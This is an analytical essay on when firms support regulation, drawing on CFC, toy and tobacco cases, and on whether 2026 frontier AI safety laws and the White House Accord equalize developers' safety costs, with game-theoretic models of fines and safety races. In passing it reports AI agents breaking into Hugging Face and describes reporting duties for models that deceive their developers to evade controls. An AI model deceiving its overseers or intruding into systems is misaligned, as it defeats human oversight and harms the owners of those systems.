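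In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. By then the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was also under pressure at home to restrict CFCs further, because the campaign group NRDC had sued it and won a settlement that required a decision on domestic production by 1986. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the Reagan administration knew American companies would be at a disadvantage if they were the only ones barred from using CFCs. In the summer of 1986 DuPont's own scientists ran the models and concluded that growing CFC production would deplete the ozone layer. That September the company came out in favour of international limits.

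DuPont always said it had followed the science. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, and less than a week later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had mentioned the financial consequences that week.

Maxwell and Briscoe think that money mattered a great deal and that the important decision had come two years earlier. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal. The company expected to sell the substitutes at five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs. Making them would take advanced engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep most competitors out. A global limit on CFCs would therefore turn a barely profitable business into a good one.

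*Du Pont*, a hostile case study, accuses the company of denial and delay, and notes that its chairman reportedly called the ozone theory "a load of rubbish" weeks after the company had advertised its promise to stop. Some observers attribute the company's change of mind in 1986 to expiring patents, but Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, says the CFC patents expired in the 1940s, far too early to explain it.

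The profit motive explains why DuPont wanted a global rule and not just an American one better than it explains why the company stopped paying for research on substitutes in the early 1980s. A firm planning for a ban would have continued that research. DuPont seems to have responded to the threat of regulation and then looked for the most profitable way to deal with it. It also miscalculated. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for a new chemical, and in 1990 Congress taxed the windfall profits and restricted some of the substitutes.

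The treaty, signed in Montreal in 1987, required a 50 percent cut in production by 2000. A 1990 revision changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000. Maxwell and Briscoe judged that the large chemical companies all gained, while small producers, especially in developing countries, lost because they couldn't make the substitutes. Consumers barely noticed, because the chemical was a tiny part of the cost of a refrigerator.

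#### How the treaty dealt with outsiders

A country that stayed out of the treaty could have kept making cheap CFCs and sold them to everyone else. The negotiators closed off that trade in several ways:

- Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty's start. UNEP's *Article 4* gives the original text, and the amended version from UNEP dates the ban from 1 January 1990 and later extends it to other chemicals.
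- They also had to draw up a list of products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, within three years. Members that didn't object to the list would then ban those products from non-members too.
- From 1993 developing-country members could no longer export CFCs to non-members.

Richer members could still export to non-members after 1993, but a change in the accounting made it unattractive. The treaty limited each country's consumption, which it defined as

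$$\text{consumption} = \text{production} + \text{imports} - \text{exports}.$$

From 1993, a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating its consumption, according to the English treaty text in East Germany's official gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989). If a country made 100 tonnes, imported none and exported 30 to a non-member, its calculated consumption would rise from 70 tonnes under the old rule to 100 under the new one. Every tonne it sold to a non-member would then use up part of the allowance for its own industry.

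Duncan Brack, who has written on trade under the Montreal Protocol, explains that a country could avoid the trade restrictions without joining if it submitted data and the members found that it was keeping to the limits on CFCs. He also reports that the negotiators later disagreed about the purpose of the restrictions. Some had mainly wanted more countries to join, while others had wanted to stop factories from moving abroad.

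The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* credits the trade ban with removing the competitive advantage of staying out of the treaty. That is plausible, though the ban worked together with financial aid. Developing countries pointed out that industrialized countries consumed more than 80 percent of CFCs, and obtained a fund in 1990 to help them pay for the change. DuPont supported the treaty only once American officials could assure it that no provision would favour European producers.

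Some companies still cheated. Governments track CFCs largely through licences and reported figures, but scientists can also measure the gases in the atmosphere. The Daily Climate's *Ozone and alcohol* describes how an unexpected rise in one type, CFC-11, revealed illegal production, with many clues pointing to China. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *2025 EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* still recommended tighter licensing to curb illegal trade, nearly four decades after the treaty.

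### Toys

In 2007 American stores had to recall millions of toys, many of them for lead paint. Mattel, the world's largest toy maker, recalled 12.7 million from that year on, according to the Handmade Toy Alliance, which represents small producers. The large toy companies asked for mandatory testing because parents had become afraid to buy toys. In 2008 Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which limited lead and certain plastic softeners and required outside laboratories to test products for children aged 12 and under.

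The rules applied to all toys sold in the United States, so manufacturers gained no advantage by being abroad. Small manufacturers were at a disadvantage, because the cost of a test depends on the toy's design and not on how many are sold. A hypothetical $500 test adds $5 per toy to a batch of 100, but only 0.05 cents per toy to a run of a million.

Mattel then got a cheaper way to comply, because the law let a company test products in its own laboratory if the lab was "firewalled", meaning protected from pressure by the rest of the business. *Plastic Politics*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that Mattel spent $1 million lobbying for this provision. Mattel got approval at the end of August 2009, just as its smaller competitors had to start paying outside testers. The Los Angeles Times' *Third-party safety tests not required for Mattel* noted that six of the recalled toys that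 had led to the law were Mattel's.

A more innocent explanation is that Mattel already had laboratories and testing in-house is quicker. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) found that Mattel's labs would protect children at least as well as an outside one, and in April 2010 it unanimously approved two more, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Other companies also benefited, and a CPSC list that brought the total to 11 firewalled labs included those of a packaging company and a Chinese printer. But the option only helped companies that could afford a laboratory. A lawyer quoted in California Apparel News' *CPSIA Testing in Focus, Exemptions for In-House Labs* said the cost was prohibitive for most children's clothing makers in Los Angeles.

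The CPSC later took measures to help small firms. In its *Regulatory Flexibility Act Review of Testing and Labeling Regulations*, commenters agreed that these measures had reduced their testing burden, and some asked for further exemptions. It would have been simpler to address the burden on small firms in the original law.

### Cigarettes

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, changed its mind about regulation after losing in court. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of the company's documents, dates the change to the late 1990s, when lawsuits and public opinion had turned against the industry. In 1998 it and the three other major tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. An internal presentation from 1999, which *Tobacco Company Efforts* quotes, called it "desirable to work with regulators" on questions such as how to measure harm. The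 company later supported a law giving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco. One version failed in 2004, and another passed in 2009.

Its main American rivals understandably opposed the bill, since limits on promotion do the least damage to a brand everybody already knows. The law also barred states from setting their own standards for cigarettes, except on fire safety. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, a critical analysis from the year the law passed, argued that this would block innovation by the states, which had brought in fire-safe cigarettes while the industry held up federal action. The FDA also had to consider whether a rule was technically achievable and whether it would create demand for contraband. The analysis predicted years of lawsuits over both questions.

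When Massachusetts proposed that tobacco companies disclose their products' ingredients, Philip Morris organized trade associations and other businesses to fight the rule, as *Hiding in the Shadows* documents. This makes it harder to believe the more charitable reading, that the company wanted one predictable regulator after a decade of lawsuits and was willing to accept real limits to get it. Its opposition suggests that it wanted a particular regulator with particular powers, and would have failed the test of accepting a federal minimum alongside stricter state laws.

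### Where the costs were equal, and how AI compares

| Industry and law | Who asked, and why then | Large and small firms | Foreign producers | How officials checked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile mills, 1833 | Owners of steam-powered mills gained, on Marvel's account | Heavier on water-mills | Outside the law | Factory inspectors | No economic ruin; water-mills continued to decline |
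| Potteries, 1864 | 26 large firms that couldn't limit child labour by agreement | Same limits for all; actual costs unknown | Outside the law | Factory inspectors | Factory law spread to other industries |
| Meat, 1906 | Chicago packers, as sales fell | Free inspection favoured large plants; small ones had to rebuild | Mattered mainly as export customers | Inspectors in the plants | Interstate packers fell from 923 to 300 in four years |
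| CFCs, 1987 | DuPont, facing stricter rules at home | Large producers all gained; small ones lost | Covered by treaty or shut out by trade limits | Reported figures, later also air measurements | Full phase-out agreed by 1990; some illegal production |
| Toys, 2008 | Large toy makers, after recalls | Small firms paid for outside tests; Mattel used its own labs | Covered if they sold in the US | Laboratory tests | 11 company labs approved; later relief for small firms |
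| Cigarettes, 2009 | Philip Morris, after legal defeats | Probably favoured the leading brand | Covered if they sold in the US | FDA | States lost power to set product standards |

The ozone treaty equalized costs among the large producers, and the pottery law probably did the same among the potteries. Two cases are weak evidence, but they share four features that the other cases mostly lack.

Both laws covered nearly every significant competitor. Fewer than half a dozen major companies dominated CFC production, and the trade limits applied to the rest of the world. Frontier AI also has only a handful of leading developers, but some of them are in China. A model can also cross a border as a download, which customs officers don't inspect as they would a shipment of CFCs.

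The burden also rose with the size of the business. A large pottery lost more hours of child labour than a small one, and a 50 percent cut took more tonnes from DuPont than from a minor producer. The toy law, by contrast, weighed more heavily on small businesses. AI safety testing resembles toy testing, because evaluating a model costs about the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. That cost is minor for companies that spend billions on computing, but it would be a heavy burden on startups if the law also covered them.

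Outsiders could check compliance with factory and CFC rules without relying on a company's good faith. An inspector could see a child at a workbench, and CFCs that a company failed to report could still be detected in the air. An unsafe AI model leaves no comparable trace before it does harm, and the tests are unreliable. Meat labels certified the contents of the can even though the inspector had seen only the live animal and its carcass. A certificate for an AI model could mislead in the same way if the developer changed the model after its only test.

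Finally, the companies had a good way to comply. A pottery could hire adults, and DuPont could sell substitutes at a higher price. The treaty created a market for those substitutes, so chemical companies competing for profit were competing to make the safer product. AI developers mostly have no separate, safer product that customers would have to buy once the law restricted the old one. For them, safety work usually delays or limits the same model they are racing to release. However, a developer well ahead in some safeguard the law is about to require would have DuPont's reason to support the law. Its competitors would probably be as suspicious as the European chemical companies were in 1986, when they feared that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough.

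## Checking which AI safety rules bind every competitor

By early December 2026, frontier developers faced four laws and one voluntary agreement on model safety. The laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act, and the agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. None of the five makes every serious competitor do the same amount of safety work, though the AI Act comes closest. The three state laws mostly require each large developer to write a safety plan and follow it, but let the developer decide how demanding the plan is.

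### Three tests

The level-playing-field argument needs a rule that passes three tests:

1. Is it legally binding? Somebody must be able to punish a developer that ignores it.
2. Does it require safety work, and not only disclosure?
3. Does it cover every serious competitor?

The test about safety work is the hardest to apply. If a developer can obey the law by honestly reporting that it did almost nothing to make its model safer, the law equalizes only the cost of writing reports.

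As Schelling's threshold implies, a law can pass the coverage test without binding every developer. It can probably omit a weak developer, but not one of the leaders.

### What the five instruments contain

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text, which sets two thresholds. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

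Only large developers have to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the law's name for a safety plan. The plan has to cover ten subjects, such as how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model from theft. It addresses catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. Every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them.

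New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature amended it in early 2026, and the governor signed the final version on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's thresholds and nearly all of its wording, but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Every two years, large developers must file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and they must also share the office's running costs. They can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current filing, but the office doesn't have to approve the model, so the filing isn't a licence.

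Illinois adopted the same template in July 2026 and added a yearly audit by an outside firm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to have a plan and to pay for an audit start a year later.

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that a company places on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It adds safety duties for models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to do large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, has systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate other models too. Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

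In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, still has to obey the Act and show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

The White House Accord dates from September 29, 2026, and fills a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). President Trump signed it with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia, and with Elon Musk of xAI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the four layers of control that the companies promised:

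- internal controls during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and preventing models from hacking
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- outside auditors who check them independently
- a committee of independent board members that reviews the audits and makes the company fix what they find.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act | White House Accord |
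|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; safety duties presumed above $10^{25}$ operations | The six companies that signed |
| Main duties | Publish and follow own safety plan; report on new models; report incidents within 15 days | Same, but incidents within 72 hours; file with the state and pay a share of costs | Same plan and reports, incidents within 72 hours; yearly outside audit | Test models; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; security | Internal controls, internal checks, outside auditors, board committee |
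| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general; the new office for missed filings | State attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office | None |
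| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; plan and audit a year later | Duties August 2, 2025; fines August 2, 2026 | September 29, 2026 |
| Enforcement by December 2026 | Possible for 11 months | Not yet possible | Not yet possible | Fines possible for 4 months | No mechanism |
| Legally binding? | Yes | From 2027 | Partly from 2027, fully from 2028 | Yes | No |
| Requires safety work? | Only what the developer's own plan promises | Same as California | Same, plus the audit | Yes, in general terms | Promises it |
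| Covers every serious competitor? | Nearly, on paper | Nearly, on paper | Nearly, on paper | Those that sell in the EU | No |

### Which ones somebody can enforce

The state laws are binding, but their penalties are small. Lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million before passing it, according to an official analysis for the California State Assembly. Since every large developer has revenue above $500 million, a single maximum fine in California is less than 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists the Illinois maximums, which are higher than California's and match New York's. A large developer that fails to file its statement in New York faces a further $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

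California and New York require smaller frontier developers to report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but the civil penalties that make these laws binding apply only to large developers. A small company that broke these rules could still face other legal trouble, such as a whistleblower's lawsuit in California.

There is little to learn yet from how officials use these powers. California's attorney general has been able to sue since January 2026, but the state's first yearly summary of safety incidents isn't due until January 2027. That summary will be anonymized and aggregated, so the public may not learn which developers had the incidents.

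Europe's maximum fine is much larger. For a developer with €20 billion in worldwide turnover, it is 3 percent of that, or €600 million. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which could cost more than the fine. Models already on sale when the duties began don't have to comply until August 2027, so they may stay below the standard until then even if the Commission is strict with new ones.

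The Accord has no penalty for breaking it. Baker Botts notes that Trump called it "morally binding". A signatory that promised audits and then skipped them might conceivably face action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is already investigating leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. But the FTC would be punishing the company for misleading people about its promise, so a company that had openly withdrawn from the Accord would be much harder to punish this way.

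### A standard and a plan the developer wrote itself

When a law sets a standard, someone other than the regulated company decides how much is enough. Parliament, for example, decided how long children could work in the potteries. Under SB 53 and its two descendants, by contrast, the developer decides how much safety work to promise, and the state can punish it for doing less than it promised.

Suppose that, of Bores's two companies, company A's plan promises six months of testing and company B's promises three. Both comply with the law, but B still launches three months earlier. The law requires every company to have a plan but does not equalize what the plans cost.

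The law may even make A's position slightly worse. If A stops testing after five months, the attorney general can fine it for breaking its plan, even though B promised only three months of testing. A careful lawyer would therefore tell A to promise less. A could still test for six months, but then nothing would stop it from cutting back when B gains ground.

Company A can also rewrite its plan. All three laws let a large developer make a material change if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. They don't prohibit changes that weaken the plan, and they don't specify what counts as a good reason, so Company A could apparently justify a change by saying that its rival tests for only three months.

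These laws stop a developer from secretly cutting its safety program or making materially misleading claims about whether it follows its plan. They also require a company with no plan to write one. California's legislature found that the major developers already had such plans voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. SB 53 brings the laggards up to the other developers' practice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 mainly as disclosure, reporting and transparency duties, which seems fair.

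The state laws also set a low minimum. They define a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, and a large developer can be fined for failing to publish a document that complies. An attorney general could probably win a case against a company whose framework contained no safeguards, but winning would be much harder if the safeguards were weak, because the laws don't specify how strong they must be.

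New York came closer to a real standard with the bill that Bores described, which would have barred a developer from releasing a model that its own tests showed to be unreasonably dangerous. The amended text has no such ban. The new office can write rules, though the extra duties the law suggests for it concern reporting and publication. But the plan must describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. New York's wording could make evasive plans harder to defend.

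Illinois goes further with its audit, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents as a move from developers' documents about themselves to independent verification. The auditor sees unredacted material, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result and must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

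But the auditor only checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, including its own plan, so a good auditor would certify company B for three months of testing as readily as company A for six. The audit is the only substantial check that the Illinois law requires regardless of what a developer's plan contains, which makes it the closest thing in the three state laws to a common safety cost.

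The EU's AI Act does set a standard. A developer with a systemic-risk model must assess and mitigate the risks even if it has never promised to. It would break the law if it did almost no safety work, even if it reported this honestly. The standard is loose, however. Those who sign the Code of Practice have to consider four named dangers (loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), but each signatory writes its own framework and its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. Unlike the authorities in California, the Commission can decide that those criteria are too weak. How far the Act equalizes costs will depend on how often the Commission does so.

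Legislators had a reasonable case for letting developers write their own plans. In 2025 they didn't know which tests would still matter in two years, and a fixed list could have forced companies to spend money on useless ones. The plans must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so they may become more alike as standards appear. Until then, copying SB 53 won't equalize safety costs, even with a much bigger fine, because the fine would make A more careful about what it promises as well as about keeping its promise.

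### Which developers and models fall outside

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. But it would be hard to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. The laws don't apply to businesses that only use, host or build products on someone else's model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. Those businesses aren't racing to train the best model, so leaving them out doesn't undermine a level playing field.

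The revenue threshold is more of a problem. A startup could raise billions from investors, train one of the best models and still have little revenue. It would have to give the state a few basic reports but would not need a safety plan. The threshold also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in March can go without a plan until the following January.

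The computing threshold can also miss developers, because it measures how much computing power a company used rather than what its model can do. A developer that matched the leaders with a tenth of the computing power could be outside all three state laws. The EU's rules are less likely to miss such a developer because their threshold is lower and the Commission can designate a model below it.

As computing gets cheaper, the fixed threshold of $10^{26}$ operations will also cover developers well behind the frontier. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful today. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but changing them would take a new law.

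The laws also treat a model differently if the developer keeps it to itself. A developer publishes its risk summary only when it deploys a model to others. Its plan still covers models it uses internally, but the summary it sends the state about them, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, is confidential. California lets the developer choose that other schedule, while New York's office has to agree to it. The AI Act mainly concerns models that companies place on the market. If developers compete by using their best models to build the next ones, a company could cut safety work on the models that outsiders can't see.

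Many serious failures would also fall outside the reporting duty. All three states would make a developer report a loss of control, or the theft, alteration or unauthorized access of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), only if it caused death or injury. A developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, and any model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The laws exclude deception that arises in an evaluation designed to provoke it. In July 2026, a large number of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. If a break-in like that hurt nobody and did less than catastrophic damage, a developer would probably have to report it only if it involved such deception. According to the California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill narrowed reporting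 to incidents that actually result in harm.

The Accord covers only the companies that signed it, which include most of the leading American developers but not Microsoft or any Chinese company. Nvidia's signature does little to equalize safety costs among competitors, because its main business is selling chips to the others.

### Congress and the Accord in December 2026

Congress had not passed a safety law for frontier developers by early December 2026. In September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the midterm elections was essentially gone. On December 2, Keith still described states as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation, and two days later AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) treated safety rules as a task for the next Congress. Members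 hoped to add limits on chip exports to the year-end defense bill, but those limits concern what China can buy and would not require American developers to test their models.

The Accord had not become law either, and AP still described it as voluntary. On October 4 Trump announced an overseer of sorts, a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that after the first meeting Clayton said the group had agreed on "a protocol and path" for ensuring that companies carried out the Accord. The group has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in regulation, so its report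 is due around the beginning of February 2027. It can talk to the companies and embarrass them, but the Accord does not give it the power to fine them.

The leading bill for 2027 is the FRONTIER Act. When the draft appeared in June, one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since been rewriting it. Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hadn't agreed to the changes. If disclosure and audits remain the core of the bill, it would extend roughly what Illinois has done to the whole country, and developers could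 still do very different amounts of safety work. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for something closer to a standard, with government authority to stop the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 and 67 if everyone votes. A bill therefore needs Republican support unless Trump changes his mind. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds members of both parties backing bills that would require frontier developers to adopt a risk framework. Such a bill would do the most to equalize costs if someone other than the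 developer decided what the framework had to achieve.

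## Working out when a penalty makes safety worth its cost

A legal standard puts developers on equal terms only if they obey it, and each developer will compare what it would gain by cheating with what it could lose. Suppose the law required six months of testing, and Bores's companies A and B could each skip one month. The profits below are invented and are in millions of dollars, with A's listed first.

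| | B tests fully | B skips a month |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 1,000 / 1,000 | 600 / 1,300 |
| A skips a month | 1,300 / 600 | 900 / 900 |

Whether or not B skips a month of testing, A earns $300 million more by skipping it than by testing fully. B faces the same choice, so both skip. Each then earns $900 million, $100 million less than if both had tested, because neither has gained a lead and both are selling a less reliable model.

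Now let a regulator punish skipping. Write $\rho$ for the chance that it detects and punishes a breach, $F$ for the fine, and $g$ for the gain from skipping. Cheating costs $\rho F$ on average, so a company that cares only about its average profit obeys when

$$\rho F > g.$$

With an expected penalty of $400 million, company A earns $900 million from skipping testing if B tests and $500 million if B skips. If A tests, it earns $1,000 million and $600 million, respectively. Both companies therefore test, neither pays a fine, and each earns $100 million more than it did without the law.

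The gain from skipping safety work can also depend on what rivals do. In the winner-takes-all contest among four developers described earlier, skipping raised a company's chance of winning three times as much when the other three did the work as when they skipped it too. A penalty just large enough to stop a company from skipping when its rivals skip would not stop it when they do the work, so the regulator has to base the penalty on the larger gain.

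A company that gets caught may also lose customers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this reputational loss, $L$, to the fine, so that a company complies when $g < \rho(F + L)$. Its example uses the maximum fine under Indian data protection law, and the other figures are made up. A company saves 100 million rupees a year by not complying ($g$), but has a 15 percent chance ($\rho$) of suffering a breach and being punished for it. It would then face a fine of 2.5 billion ($F$) and a reputational loss of 1 billion ($L$). The expected cost is 525 million, about five times the saving, and compliance would pay even if the chance were only 3 percent. The book concludes that such fines are large enough and that the regulator's ability to catch offenders is the weak point. Frontier AI is a harder case because the gain from cheating can be much larger relative to the fine.

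### A developer with $40 billion in revenue

A hypothetical developer with $40 billion in annual revenue gains $300 million by skipping a month of testing. That is a reasonable guess, since it is less than a tenth of one month's revenue. To deter the developer, the fine must exceed the gain divided by the chance of being caught, $F > g/\rho$. That means more than $3 billion if the regulator catches one breach in ten, or more than $600 million if it catches half.

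| | 10% chance of detection | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine needed to deter | over $3 billion | over $600 million | over $300 million |
| Expected penalty, $1 million cap | $0.1 million | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| Expected penalty, cap of 3% of turnover | $120 million | $600 million | $1.2 billion |

A $1 million cap, as in California, is far too low in this example, because the developer would still be $299 million better off even if the regulator caught it every time. Counting violations separately would help, but the state would need more than 300 of them if detection were certain, and more than 3,000 if the chance of detection were 10 percent.

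The European cap of 3 percent of turnover would allow a fine of $1.2 billion, which is enough if the chance of detection is above 25 percent. At 10 percent, it deters only violations that gain the developer less than $120 million. A legislator could raise the cap or pay for more inspectors, and doubling either the fine or the chance of detection has the same effect in this calculation. The $1.2 billion is a maximum, however, and a developer that expects a regulator to impose a quarter of it will base its decision on that lower figure.

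The regulator may also be able to ban the model from sale. This developer takes in about $3.3 billion a month. If all of that revenue comes from the model and half of it is profit, a ban of about two months would deter the breach even at a 10 percent chance of detection.

Delay is a milder penalty. To deter a developer from skipping a month of testing, the regulator has to delay the release by more than the month it skipped, since otherwise a developer that got caught would be no worse off than one that had obeyed. If each month of delay costs $300 million, the delay has to exceed ten months at a 10 percent chance of detection, or two months at 50 percent. Delays also hurt a startup with no revenue, for which a fine set as a percentage of turnover would be trivial.

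The fine can be smaller if getting caught would also damage the developer's reputation. If that damage would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business, the fine needed at a 10 percent chance of detection falls from $3 billion to $2 billion. With fines capped at $1 million, however, almost the whole $3 billion penalty would have to come from lost business, which is possible only if customers hear about the breach and care.

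*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to an AI model to other businesses. Audits and fines make the company spend more on safety without a government subsidy, but they also reduce its profits, which might slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits, but taxpayers fund them.

### When the first to finish takes everything

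A month's head start might be worth much more than $300 million if the first company to build a very powerful AI takes nearly everything. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race. Each of $n$ teams has a fixed capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

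A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the *enmity* between teams. If $e$ is 0, the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if $e$ is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and that capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and $\mu$ with equal likelihood. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it also runs an extra risk of $\varepsilon$ in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one time in $n$. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal, at

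$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With $\mu = 1$, two teams with the maximum enmity choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Five such teams bring it to 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk entirely.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead, $\Delta$. To overtake a leader whose safety level is $s$, the second team has to go below $s - \Delta$, and it will do this only if winning at that level is better than losing, which is worth $(1 - e)s$. The leader can therefore choose $s = \Delta/e$ without being overtaken. With maximum enmity ($e = 1$) and a lead of 0.2, its safety level is only 0.2. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk for two such teams is 67 percent, compared with 50 percent when they know nothing about capabilities. A transparency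 law that revealed the capabilities of each developer's unreleased models could therefore make the race more dangerous, though a company can report on its safety work without revealing those capabilities.

Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements that would let teams escape this outcome, but they don't analyse a legal minimum. It is easy to add one. Let the law require a safety level $m$, higher than the teams would choose for themselves. In the case where nobody knows any capabilities, every team does exactly the minimum, and the difference between two scores is

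$$(c_1 - m) - (c_2 - m) = c_1 - c_2.$$

Under the law, every team bears the same safety cost, so the cost cancels out and the most capable team wins. That team would have won without the law too, because every team was cutting safety by the same amount and none gained an advantage from the risk. With two teams, maximum enmity and $\mu = 1$, a minimum safety level of 0.8 cuts the risk of disaster from 50 percent to 20 percent. Each team still wins half the time, and its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.40.

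If the leader's lead is public, the leader can exceed the minimum safety level $m$, because its rival can no longer go below $m$. With maximum enmity, a lead of 0.2 and a minimum of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.7.

Teams still have an incentive to cheat, because a team whose rival obeys the minimum of 0.8 does best by cutting its own safety to about 0.69. This raises its chance of winning from 50 to 61 percent and its expected payoff from 0.40 to about 0.417, so an expected penalty of about 1.7 percent of the prize would deter it. If winning were worth $1 trillion, the expected penalty would have to be about $17 billion, and with a 50 percent chance of detection the fine would have to be about $33 billion. A cap of 3 percent of turnover would limit the fine on the $40 billion developer to $1.2 billion, which is far too low because a company's revenue this year is a poor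 measure of what it might gain by winning.

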